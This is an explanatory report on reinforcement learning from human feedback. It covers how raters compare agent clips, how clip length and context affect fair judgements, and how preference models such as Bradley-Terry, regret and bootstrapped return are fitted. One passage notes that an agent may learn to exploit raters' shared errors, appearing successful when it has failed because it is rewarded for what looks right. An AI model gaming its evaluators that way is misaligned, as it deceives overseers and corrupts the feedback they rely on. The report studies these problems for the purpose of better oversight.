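# What Information Human Raters Need to Judge an Agent's Behaviour Fairly

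## How people rate agents, and what makes a rating accurate and fair

An AI agent is a system that acts step by step in an environment. Examples include a simulated robot learning to walk and a language model using a computer. For much of what people want agents to do, nobody can write down a rule that scores success. Developers therefore show people samples of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and use the answers to train or test the agent. This report calls these people raters, though they are also called annotators, labellers or evaluators.

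Raters often have very little information. They may see only a clip of a second or two, without knowing what came before or after it or what the agent can do. Whether that is enough depends partly on how their judgement will be used.

### One cycle of training

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that most later work follows. We can introduce the terms with a simplified version of a task from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), in which a van drives on a grid of streets. The van loses one point for every move, and the run ends when the van reaches its destination.

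The van's state is the cell it occupies, and an action is a move to a neighbouring cell. The reward is the number given for each step, here −1, and the reward function is the rule that sets it. A policy is the rule the van uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one full run. A segment is part of a trajectory, and is called a clip when raters watch it as video. The value of a state is the total reward expected from that state onward. A cell four moves from the destination has a value of −4 under the best possible policy, and a lower value under a policy that takes detours.

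Training then repeats in a loop. The van drives under its current policy, which may be random at the start, and the system stores the trajectories. Software takes pairs of segments from them and shows each pair to a rater, who picks one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The software then fits a reward function to all the choices so far by searching for the rewards that make those choices most likely. The van trains to maximise this fitted reward, and its new policy produces new trajectories for raters to compare.

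In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A reward function fitted to their judgements provided the rewards for the rest of the training. A consistent mistake by raters can therefore affect an agent's behaviour in situations that no rater saw.

Researchers have studied the rater's part of this loop less than the other parts. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, point out that many papers replace the rater with a program that always prefers the segment with the higher reward. Unlike a human rater, such a program never gets tired, loses concentration or misunderstands the task.

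### From choices to numbers

To fit a reward function, the software needs a preference model: an assumed formula linking what a rater values to the probability of each choice. The standard one dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry. Add up the rewards inside each segment (its partial return) and call the two totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The probability that the rater picks the first segment is

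$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate rewards from choices. If raters pick clip A over clip B 73 times in 100, the best fit gives A a reward one point higher than B's. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. That lowers the 88% to 84% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the difference.

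The rater in this formula makes more mistakes when the two segments are close in reward, and the mistakes aren't biased towards either segment. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call this too simple, because real feedback depends on the person and the setting, and changes as the person learns or tires. Missing information is an especially difficult case, because a rater who cannot see that the van has hit something will make the same wrong choice every time, and the fitting procedure will infer a large difference in reward from that consistency.

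The formula also leaves out everything outside the segment. If two vans both start four moves from the destination, and one drives two cells towards it while the other drives two cells away, both have a partial return of −2. The formula therefore predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either van, though Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the one that gets closer. Other preference models, such as those based on regret or bootstrapped return, account for where a segment leads.

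Bradley-Terry is still the standard for language models. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes five-point rating scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie, but in practice almost everyone reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The training data then doesn't show whether a rater found one answer slightly better or far better.

### Three measures of accuracy

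Researchers can check raters' judgements against the true reward function when they know it. Knox and colleagues told participants what each event on the van's route was worth in dollars, let them drive the van, and then collected 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The researchers could then compare each judgement with the rewards they had set. This works only in tasks simple enough to have a known reward, and even then, which judgement counts as correct depends on the preference model, as the example of the two vans shows. Departures from the reward function are not always harmful. On some of the tasks in Christiano and colleagues' study, human judgements trained a better agent than the true reward did, perhaps because people also gave credit for progress.

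Agreement between raters is a popular measure because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. However, even competent raters can have low agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model study in which researchers and their paid raters agreed 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, while the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset. Agreement can also be high by chance. Two raters who each pick the left-hand clip nine times in ten without watching will agree 82% of the time. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, therefore recommends measures that correct for chance.

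The third measure is how well an agent behaves after being trained on the judgements. This is closest to what developers care about, but it is expensive, and a bad result may come from the fitting or the training rather than the raters. It can also differ sharply from success at predicting choices. Suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step of the van's journey, so that each move earns +1 instead of −1. Two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change and the formula predicts every choice as well as before. But the best policy is now to drive around forever without arriving. Knox and colleagues use this example against partial return. Lambert makes the general point about language models, calling a fitted reward function's accuracy at predicting choices "a proxy for a proxy".

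### How everyone can agree and be wrong

If nine raters each have an 80% chance of judging a pair correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if all nine watch a flat video in which nobody can judge depth, and a robot's hand looks as if it has reached an object when it hasn't, they may all agree on the wrong answer. Adding ninety more raters would only make that answer look more certain. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a real case of raters misjudging depth in video, and warn that an agent may learn to exploit such errors because it is rewarded for whatever looks right.

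Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model a rating as the truth plus three kinds of error: one from the item, one from the rater's stable tendencies, and one from momentary lapses. Repeated answers from one person average out the lapses, and a varied group of raters can average out individual tendencies. Neither removes error from the item, such as error caused by a fact missing from the clip, because every rater sees the same item.

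Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that two groups of raters can each look reliable while measuring different things. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. Each panel was internally consistent. For example, one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the experts' average had almost no correlation with the crowd's (0.01 to 0.07). The crowd's scores varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the cause of the disagreement is unclear because the experts also saw each other's scores before a second round of rating.

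### A working definition of a fair judgement

Outside simple tasks, there is no known reward function to check ratings against, so accuracy needs another standard. We can call a rating fair if the same rater, with the same values, would still give it when fully informed. Full information includes what the agent did, what it could observe, what resulted from its actions and what it was capable of.

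The definition assumes that a verdict can change while the values behind it stay fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports this by arguing that people build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things, but sometimes poor evidence. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) likewise distinguishes "deep" preferences, the ones that would best satisfy people's values, from the preferences people state or their conduct suggests. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) provide experimental support in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They held the rewards in a task fixed and changed only the information on screen, the raters' training or the wording of the question. The raters' choices changed, most clearly with the added information and the training.

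Some raters may have no settled view that more information could improve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater has no opinion, there is no answer to what their fully informed verdict would be. This is probably less of a problem when raters judge whether an agent crashed than when they judge contested questions of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people likely have stable preferences when the options they compare clearly differ in quality.

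The fair judgement may not be the one that trains the best agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. A rater who assumes perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and a clumsy car that learns from that choice may drive off the cliff. They define the ideal rater as the one whose beliefs about the agent lead to the best policy that training can reach.

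Fairness and policy quality should usually coincide as standards, because a fully informed rater knows how clumsy the agent is. In a small simulated grid with cliffs, a flawless agent earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated rater knew it was flawless, and only 1.71 when the rater believed it acted at random 30% of the time. But an agent that acted at random 10% of the time earned 3.11 when the rater wrongly believed it was flawless, and 1.47 when the rater knew the true rate. One small grid is thin evidence, but it is enough reason to treat the two as separate standards.

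No rater is ever fully informed, so the practical test is to give the same rater more information and see whether the verdict changes. A change shows that the information mattered, but not that the new verdict is fairer. For example, a genuine clip of the agent's worst moment would make many raters' verdicts less fair, so Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the agent's behaviour.

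### Missing facts, carelessness and values

Suppose two raters disagree about whether the van should scrape past a roadblock, as it does in one clip, or take a long detour, as it does in the other. One rater may not know that the scrape does almost no harm, may have clicked the wrong button at the end of a long session, or may mind damage more than delay. The logged choices look identical in all three cases, but the rater needs more information in the first, a rest or an attention check in the second, and no correction in the third.

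Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make similar distinctions in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, based on a review of 132 publications and ten interviews. They use "error" for raters not following the instructions and "subjectivity" for judgements that depend on personal values. They divide missing information into "ambiguity", where the instructions leave something out, and "impossibility", where the sample leaves something out. Better instructions can fix ambiguity but not impossibility. Managers often mistake both for carelessness, and Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers rejected, and refused to pay, large numbers of raters over disagreements that probably came from the task.

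Asking the same rater the same question twice helps to show whether the rater is careless or has no real opinion. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that people scoring agents in three games gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. Few researchers check for this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language research papers did so. If the answers are consistent, the next step is to give raters the fact they were missing. If raters still disagree after both steps, they may well differ in values, and for such cases Chew and colleagues let the true answer differ from rater to rater.

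Common practice is cruder. Knox and colleagues discarded participants who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred driving into a sheep. They attributed that preference to poor understanding or inattention, without trying to determine which. That was reasonable when the researchers had fixed the values in advance. When raters apply their own values, the same filter could discard an honest minority opinion.

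### What varies, and five views of what raters need

Even with the same rater, a rating task can vary in the length of the sample, the context shown with it, and what the rater knows about the agent's abilities and aims. Changing these involves trade-offs. For example, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found clips of 50 steps too short for judging behaviour, but limited clips to 200 steps because much longer ones are harder for reward-learning methods to use.

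Researchers differ over which of these deserves the effort, and their positions come down to five:

- Short clips are enough, because quick judgements are cheap and a large number of them will add up to a good reward function.
- Raters need to judge where a segment leads, since a good stretch of behaviour can end in a hopeless position and a costly one in a strong position.
- Raters need to know what the agent is trying to do, because the same movement can be a blunder or a sensible step depending on its aim.
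- Raters need to see what happened out of sight and what eventually came of it, because an agent can look successful when it has failed.
- Raters need help in getting through the record, the full log of what an agent did, because a long one can contain every relevant fact and still defeat an unaided reader.

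## The case for short clips, and how short is too short

The argument for short clips is that they get more information from each hour of a rater's time. A choice between two samples gives the software roughly one bit of information, whether the samples last a second or an hour, and raters can make more choices per hour when the samples are short.

At the playback speeds that Christiano and colleagues used, a simulated robot's run of 1,000 steps lasts 25 to 100 seconds, depending on the task. A rater who watched two such runs side by side could judge at most 144 pairs an hour, and only 36 on the slowest tasks. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips of one to two seconds instead. The raters took three to five seconds per answer on average, or 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. To justify the extra time, a judgement of a whole run would have to be as useful as 5 to 33 judgements of clips.

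A whole run contains more evidence than a clip, but much of it is redundant. The rewards in these robot tasks depended on positions, distances and speeds, so a robot that runs well for a minute also runs well in almost any 1.5 seconds of that minute. The software also has to work out which actions deserved the credit for a verdict, and a clip narrows the candidates from 1,000 to a few dozen. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used clips and collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times as much human time.

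### What a few hours of rating achieved

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Raters gave 700 answers on each of eight robot tasks and 5,500 on each of seven Atari games. The researchers did the rating themselves on two of the robot tasks. For comparison, they also trained agents with a synthetic rater, a program that answers according to the true reward.

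On the robot tasks, 700 synthetic answers produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were better. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched a synthetic rater that gave 40% fewer answers. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

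They also trained behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A one-legged robot learned from 900 answers to do backflips and land upright, and giving those answers took less than an hour. This is probably the best evidence for short clips, although the raters were again the researchers, who knew exactly what they wanted. The results from human raters on the standard tasks are also limited because each comes from a single training run.

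The raters knew more than the clips showed them. Before rating an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes because, as the instructions explained, it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. For the robots, they had a guide to what to look for and how to break ties. It told them to put standing upright ahead of speed when rating the four-legged robot, and Christiano and colleagues think this advice is why the human answers beat the synthetic ones. The experiment therefore shows that short clips can be enough for raters who already understand the task, but it is much weaker evidence about raters who have only the clip.

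The instructions also told raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and whether one agent had more lives left than the other. If the agent had died before the clip began, they were to treat its play as average. These rules bring raters closer to the standard preference model, but they also stop raters from judging where a segment leads, which other researchers want them to do.

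A rater who could not follow a clip could press "can't tell", and the software left that pair out of the data. This is a sensible safeguard, because a forced guess would count as a real preference. However, the instructions asked raters to use the button as little as possible, so some confused raters may have guessed anyway.

### How they chose the length

When Christiano and colleagues showed synthetic raters single frames instead of clips of the robot tasks, the agents did much worse. Matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. They also found that asking people about longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

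The researchers chose a clip length based on how long raters took to answer. Raters needed a while to work out what was going on in very short clips, but with longer clips their answer time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers looked for the shortest clip at which this proportional growth had begun.

For example, suppose a rater needs three seconds to answer about any clip of up to 1.5 seconds. Cutting the clip to 0.75 seconds then saves no time and removes half the evidence. Suppose also that above 1.5 seconds, doubling the clip's length doubles the time the rater needs. A three-second clip then takes as long to rate as two 1.5-second clips, but gives one answer instead of two. If two answers about short clips are worth more than one answer about a long clip, 1.5 seconds is the best length.

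The finding that longer clips helped less per frame supports that last condition, but the evidence is thin because the researchers described their tests of length in a single paragraph, without figures. The rule also has to give different lengths for different tasks, because the time people need to grasp a situation depends on how complicated it is.

### The failure on Qbert

In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, while avoiding enemies and staying on the pyramid. The agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

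The synthetic rater makes this explanation more plausible. It judged clips of the same length, and the agent trained on its judgements eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. So 1.7 seconds of Qbert was enough for a program that could read the reward at every step, but apparently not for people, who had to work out from the picture which hops were good.

But the researchers did not repeat the experiment with longer clips, and a single failed run could have other causes, such as contractors applying different standards. People can also judge short clips of some games well. The driving game Enduro was one of the tasks where training on human judgements worked better than training on the true reward, because raters gave credit for closing in on other cars as well as for passing them.

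### An error bound for segment length

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis of the trade-off that Christiano and colleagues found by trial. It assumes that raters judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards inside the segment plus the rater's own estimate of what the last state is worth. It then analyses how segment length affects the error in estimating how much reward the agent's policy collects.

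If raters can watch $N$ steps in total and each segment is $L$ steps long, they can make $N/(2L)$ comparisons, since each comparison uses two segments. Two kinds of error follow.

One source of error is the rater's estimate of the segment's last state, which may be wrong by up to some amount $\nu$. The model multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step into the future. An ending $L-1$ steps after the start of the segment therefore contributes an error of at most $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$. This bound shrinks as the segment gets longer, because less of the total depends on the rater's guess.

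The other comes from having few samples. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and longer segments mean fewer samples, so this error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{L/N}$. It also scales with the largest total a run can reach, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two gives a limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

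For illustration, take $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the largest possible total is 10, and suppose raters misjudge endings by up to 2 points. With 10,000 steps of viewing and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Segment length (steps) | Error from few samples | Error from misjudged endings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 1.36 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
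| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The best length here is about 23 steps. With ten times as much viewing, it rises to about 36, because there are enough samples even when each clip is longer. With a tenth as much viewing, the best length is a single step. So if the model is right, the case for very short clips is strongest when feedback is scarce, and developers with more rater time should use longer clips as well as more of them.

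Assmus and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a running robot. They tried segments of 5 to 40 steps under six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 repetitions. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts. In other simulations, they compared their segment-based method with methods that use whole runs, keeping the number of steps viewed equal. On all three robot tasks, their method did best when runs were longest, with at least one of the segment lengths they tried. The methods differed in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap.

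I would not use the formula to choose a clip length in seconds. It counts only the steps viewed, but raters also spend time working out what is happening, which made very short clips an inefficient use of their time for Christiano and colleagues. It also treats $\nu$ as the same for every length, though someone who has watched an agent for one step surely has less idea of how it will carry on than someone who has watched it for fifty. Both simplifications make short segments look better than they are. The formula also ignores the chance that a rater loses track of a long segment, which makes long segments look better than they are.

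The simulated raters also had advantages. They based their estimate of an ending on the rewards the agent went on to collect, which a person watching a clip cannot see. The simulation also used 50 answers about every pair to estimate how strong the preference was. Paying 50 people to judge each pair would undo much of the saving from short clips.

### Which steps earned the credit

Longer segments also make it harder to tell which steps led to the rater's judgement. If a rater prefers a clip in which the van makes five moves, the high total could come from one excellent move or five decent ones, and the comparison is consistent with both. Knox and colleagues suspected a tradeoff between this difficulty and a benefit of length, which is that longer segments cover more varied combinations of events.

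They tested segments of 1 to 20 steps on 30 randomly generated versions of the van task, using synthetic raters and between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. When the raters judged by partial return, longer segments helped. The rank correlation between segment length and results was 0.80 for raters who made no errors and 0.51 for raters who made random errors, where 1 means every increase in length improves results and 0 means length makes no difference. When the raters judged by regret (how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones), length had no significant effect without errors and only a minor effect with them. This is probably because regret already accounts for where each action leads, even in a one-step segment.

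This experiment held the number of comparisons fixed and let the viewing time vary, so a rater judging 20-step segments watched 20 times as much as a rater judging single steps. The result agrees with the finding by Christiano and colleagues that longer clips help more per clip, but it doesn't show which length makes the best use of a rater's hour. It does show that the best length depends on what raters consider when they choose. Shortening clips does more harm if raters consider only the rewards inside the clip.

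*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) made the fairer comparison by keeping the total number of steps roughly the same at every segment length, for example with 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments or 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. It used ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. The synthetic rater was a highly trained agent whose action probabilities determined which segment was better.

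When the policy was trained in the usual way, using a fitted score for each step, performance fell sharply as soon as segments were longer than one step, with most of the drop coming by about 16 steps. This appears to be the strongest experimental result in favour of extremely short segments, but the rater was a program that could evaluate a single action perfectly well, and Taranovic and colleagues say that one step gives too little context for a reliable preference.

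Their own method avoids much of this problem by scoring whole segments and raising or lowering the probability of all the actions in a segment together. Its performance stayed much more stable as segments grew longer. In a further test, they fitted the scores once, on 64-step segments, and then updated the policy using pieces of different lengths. The success rate was 78.2% with 64-step pieces and 64.3% with 8-step pieces.

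The difficulty of assigning credit therefore depends partly on the software, and better software weakens one of the arguments for short clips. But the method gives every action in a segment the same weight, so it suits behaviour that is consistently good or bad for a while. It would still have trouble with a segment that mixes a brilliant move with a terrible one, and longer segments are more likely to contain such mixtures.

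### When two clips look alike

Short clips can also fail because the two behaviours hardly differ in the time available. Suppose one robot earns 0.02 points more per step than another. Over 25 steps the difference is half a point, and the standard formula predicts that a rater picks the better robot 62% of the time. Over 100 steps the difference is two points, and the prediction rises to 88%.

People do make more mistakes on close pairs. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) rated pairs of 1.5-second clips themselves, answering 60 questions for each of several differences in reward. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They knew the tasks well, so ordinary raters would probably do worse. They did not try longer clips, so we can only infer from the formula that longer ones would have helped.

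The usual way of choosing which pairs to show makes the problem worse because it tends to pick the pairs that people find hardest to judge. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward functions at once and showed raters the pairs on which the three disagreed most, expecting those answers to be the most informative. But the functions tend to agree when one clip is clearly better and disagree when the clips are nearly equal, because small errors in each function can then tip the prediction either way. Mu and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that disagreement rises as the true difference between the clips shrinks. Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that their method sometimes led to worse agents than choosing pairs at random.

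Mu and colleagues kept the clips short and changed how the pairs were chosen. Their agent first learns a range of distinct behaviours without any feedback. The software then gives priority to pairs whose two clips come from behaviours with different expected rewards. They tested this with a synthetic rater that guesses whenever two runs are too close in total reward. This rater could tell apart 24% to 36% of the pairs selected by disagreement, depending on the task, and 29% to 48% of those selected by the new method. In a small test, people also labelled the new pairs more accurately. Better selection is an alternative to longer clips, but it can't remove the problem, because once an agent is nearly as good as it can be, the remaining choices are between good and slightly better behaviour.

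Human raters fell behind at about that stage in the most thorough comparison of people with synthetic raters, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues' *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). More than 2,000 people took part, and 50 judged each pair of clips of a two-legged figure learning to stand, walk or run. The researchers scored each agent's performance as a fraction of that of an agent trained on the true reward.

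In the first round, when the figure was mostly flailing, people and the program judged the same pairs. Agents trained on the human answers scored higher on all three tasks, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. The program always picked one of the pair, even when the difference was trivial, while people often called a tie. Metcalf and colleagues think those ties made the human answers more useful.

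The two kinds of agent did about equally well over the rest of the feedback period. After the last round, the agents trained on synthetic answers kept improving and pulled ahead, reaching 0.96 against 0.61 for standing, 0.91 against 0.80 for walking and 0.60 against 0.53 for running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide an agent as its behaviour approaches the target. If this happens because the clips look too much alike, the best clip length should increase during training, from a second or two while the agent is falling over to something longer once it can walk.

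Some of their other results don't fit this explanation well. If raters were finding it harder to see a difference, they should have agreed with one another less, but agreement rose from near chance in the first round to a moderate level in the last. For standing and running, human answers also matched the synthetic ones slightly more closely towards the end. Raters may instead have seen the differences but agreed on a standard other than the programmed one. The agent that people had taught to walk was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once. Longer clips would help raters who can't see a difference, but would do little for raters applying the wrong standard, who need a better description of the task.

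### Letting raters ask for more

All the studies above fixed the clip length in advance. None of the researchers tried the obvious alternative of starting with a short clip and letting raters extend it when they need to. This would be useful when raters would otherwise press the "can't tell" button. In the first round of the study by Metcalf and colleagues, "cannot tell" won the vote on 27 of the 200 pairs, and the researchers discarded those pairs. A few more seconds of video might have made some of them usable, while the clips in the other 173 pairs could have stayed short.

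After a rater compares two clips, Mu and colleagues automatically cut shorter pieces from them and reuse the rater's verdict for the pieces, to get more training data from each answer. This assumes the verdict applies equally to every part of a clip. If the rater preferred a clip because of a jump in its last few frames, a piece without the jump gets the wrong label.

If a rater extends only one of two clips of the van, from three moves to five, that clip's partial return drops from −3 to −5. The standard formula then predicts that the rater will like it less, however well the van drove. Extending both clips by the same amount avoids this. The software should also record that the rater asked for longer clips, because pairs that need a longer look are probably closer or more confusing than the rest.

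Raters may also fail to ask for a longer clip when they need one. People ask when they notice that something is missing, but a misleading clip may look clear. Tired raters who are paid per answer also have a reason not to ask. A developer might therefore extend a random sample of clips, whether or not raters asked, and check how often the verdict changes.

### What would settle the best length

None of these studies published figures on how clip length affects human raters. Christiano and colleagues varied clip length with human raters but published no figures. Knox and colleagues, Assmus and colleagues, and Taranovic and colleagues published figures but used synthetic raters, which need no time to understand a situation and never lose track of it. Metcalf and colleagues and Mu and colleagues measured the accuracy of real people but did not vary clip length.

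A better experiment would randomly assign raters to clips of, say, half a second, 1.5 seconds, 5 seconds, 15 seconds or a whole run. Each group would get the same number of paid minutes rather than the same number of questions, since the claim for short clips is about value per hour. The tasks should have a known reward, so that the researchers can check the answers and the agents trained on them. At least one task should be like running, where quality is visible at every moment, and at least one like Qbert, where it isn't. Testing pairs of clips from both early and late in training would show whether the best length grows as the agent improves. Training on the same answers with step-by-step and whole-segment methods would show how much of the result depends on the training method.

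If clips of one or two seconds worked best on both tasks and at both stages, the case for short clips would be very strong. If they worked best only on running, or only at the early stage, developers would need to set the length separately for each task and stage, and Qbert would look less like an isolated failure. If people did better with 5-second clips of Qbert but still made mistakes that a sentence of background would have prevented, the money would be better spent on providing background than on longer clips.

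The experiment would need only about $1,800 in raters' wages, at the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed. It would test five clip lengths on two tasks, with five training runs for each combination and five hours of rating per run, for a total of 250 hours.

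## Judging a segment by where it leads

How long a clip needs to be depends partly on what raters look for in it. The case for short clips assumes that raters add up the good and bad things that happen on screen. A second view is that they judge whether the agent ended the clip in a better position than it started. To do that, they need to understand the agent's situation at the start and end of the clip and how the task works. For example, only someone who knows chess can watch five moves without a capture and say which side improved its position.

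The two views differ most in tasks where every step earns the same reward until the end. Knox and colleagues give chess, Go, soccer and reaching a goal quickly as examples.

### Three formulas for scoring a segment

Suppose a segment starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_n$, and earns rewards $r_1$ to $r_n$ along the way. Its partial return ignores both states:

$$\text{partial return} = r_1 + \dots + r_n$$

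Regret, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses $V^*(s)$, the value of a state under the best possible policy. It takes what the agent could have earned from the start and subtracts what it did earn plus what it can still earn from the end:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[\,r_1 + \dots + r_n + V^*(s_n)\,\right]$$

A segment's regret is zero if every action in it was the best one available and positive otherwise, so raters should prefer the segment with less regret. This version assumes that each action has a predictable result.

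Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue for bootstrapped return instead. It leaves out the start and replaces the true value of the end with $\hat V(s_n)$, the rater's own estimate, which may be wrong:

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = r_1 + \dots + r_n + \hat V(s_n)$$

Take two vans that are both five moves from their destination, with each move costing 1. One drives two cells towards the destination and the other drives two cells away. The first now has three moves left, so its final state is worth −3, and the second has seven left, so its final state is worth −7. If the rater estimates these values correctly, the scores are:

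| Score | Two cells towards | Two cells away | Chance that a rater prefers the first van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | −5 | −9 | 98% |

The last column comes from putting each score into the standard formula for choices, with the sign of regret reversed.

Regret and bootstrapped return can rank segments differently when the segments start in different places. Suppose one van starts three moves from the destination, drives one cell away and comes back. Another starts nine moves away and drives two cells closer. The first has a regret of 2 and a bootstrapped return of −5, while the second has a regret of 0 and a bootstrapped return of −9. The regret formula gives a rater an 88% chance of preferring the second van, which drove better, but the bootstrapped formula gives a 98% chance of preferring the first, which is closer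 to arriving.

Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, with two cars moving fast near a brick wall. One is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. The other narrowly avoids a crash and escapes with a scrape. The clip includes the penalty for the scrape but not the penalty for the crash, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only the events in the clip, and raters who took that literally would also prefer the car that is about to crash.

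If the clip ran for another second, it would include the crash, and partial return would give the sensible answer too. When two runs start in the same state, have predictable results and continue until the task is over, regret and partial return rank them identically. So the choice between the two formulas matters mainly for clips. A longer clip can sometimes make up for a rater's lack of foresight, though in chess it might have to last until the end of the game.

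### What a rater's choices can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which kind of choice would teach the software more, regardless of how people actually choose. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments would be enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the rater's own.

They prove that regret passes this test. Segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the rater ranks the zero-regret segments highest. Those segments show the best actions in every state, and therefore the best policies.

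Partial return can fail in three situations. One is a task whose runs can end at different times. In such a task, raters' choices can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward, as in the example of the van that earns +1 per move.

It can also fail when raters never make mistakes. Suppose the van can finish at once at a cost of 10, or take a two-move route that costs either 4 or 6 per move. The route is better at 4 per move, which totals 8, but worse at 6, which totals 12. A rater who compares single moves by their cost will prefer a move that costs 4 or 6 to one that costs 10, so the answers are the same in both cases. Raters who sometimes err would give the software more information, because they err more often when the costs are close. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely on errors following such a precise pattern.

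The third situation is a segment of only one step. A single step contains no later rewards, so developers cannot infer the rater's discount factor from choices between single steps, even though that factor can determine which policy is best. This affects language models because developers usually treat each response as a single step.

These results hold for raters who give unlimited answers and follow a formula exactly. They show that judging a segment by where it leads could be more informative, but not that people judge segments this way.

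### How people chose in the delivery task

To find out, Knox and colleagues used a more complicated version of the van task, on a grid of 100 cells. The van lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks took away 1. The run ended when the van reached the destination, for +50, or hit a sheep, for −50. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out from most cells. This made the task a fair test for regret, which assumes that raters can recognise the best actions.

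The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid each $5. After practising with the van, each person judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers excluded 58 people based on the comprehension test and 35 based on the sheep criterion. The remaining 50 understood the task best and were probably better than most at seeing where a segment led.

The participants did consider more than the rewards. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the van whose position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The researchers then measured how well each formula predicted the 1,812 judgements, using log loss, a standard measure of error. Guessing 50% every time scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57.

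Those figures roughly correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of 50%, 54% and 56%. Regret was the better formula, but neither was good at predicting individual choices. This is partly because some participants answered "same", and no formula of this kind can do better than 50% on those pairs. The researchers chose many of the pairs because the formulas disagreed on them, so the gap between the formulas might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

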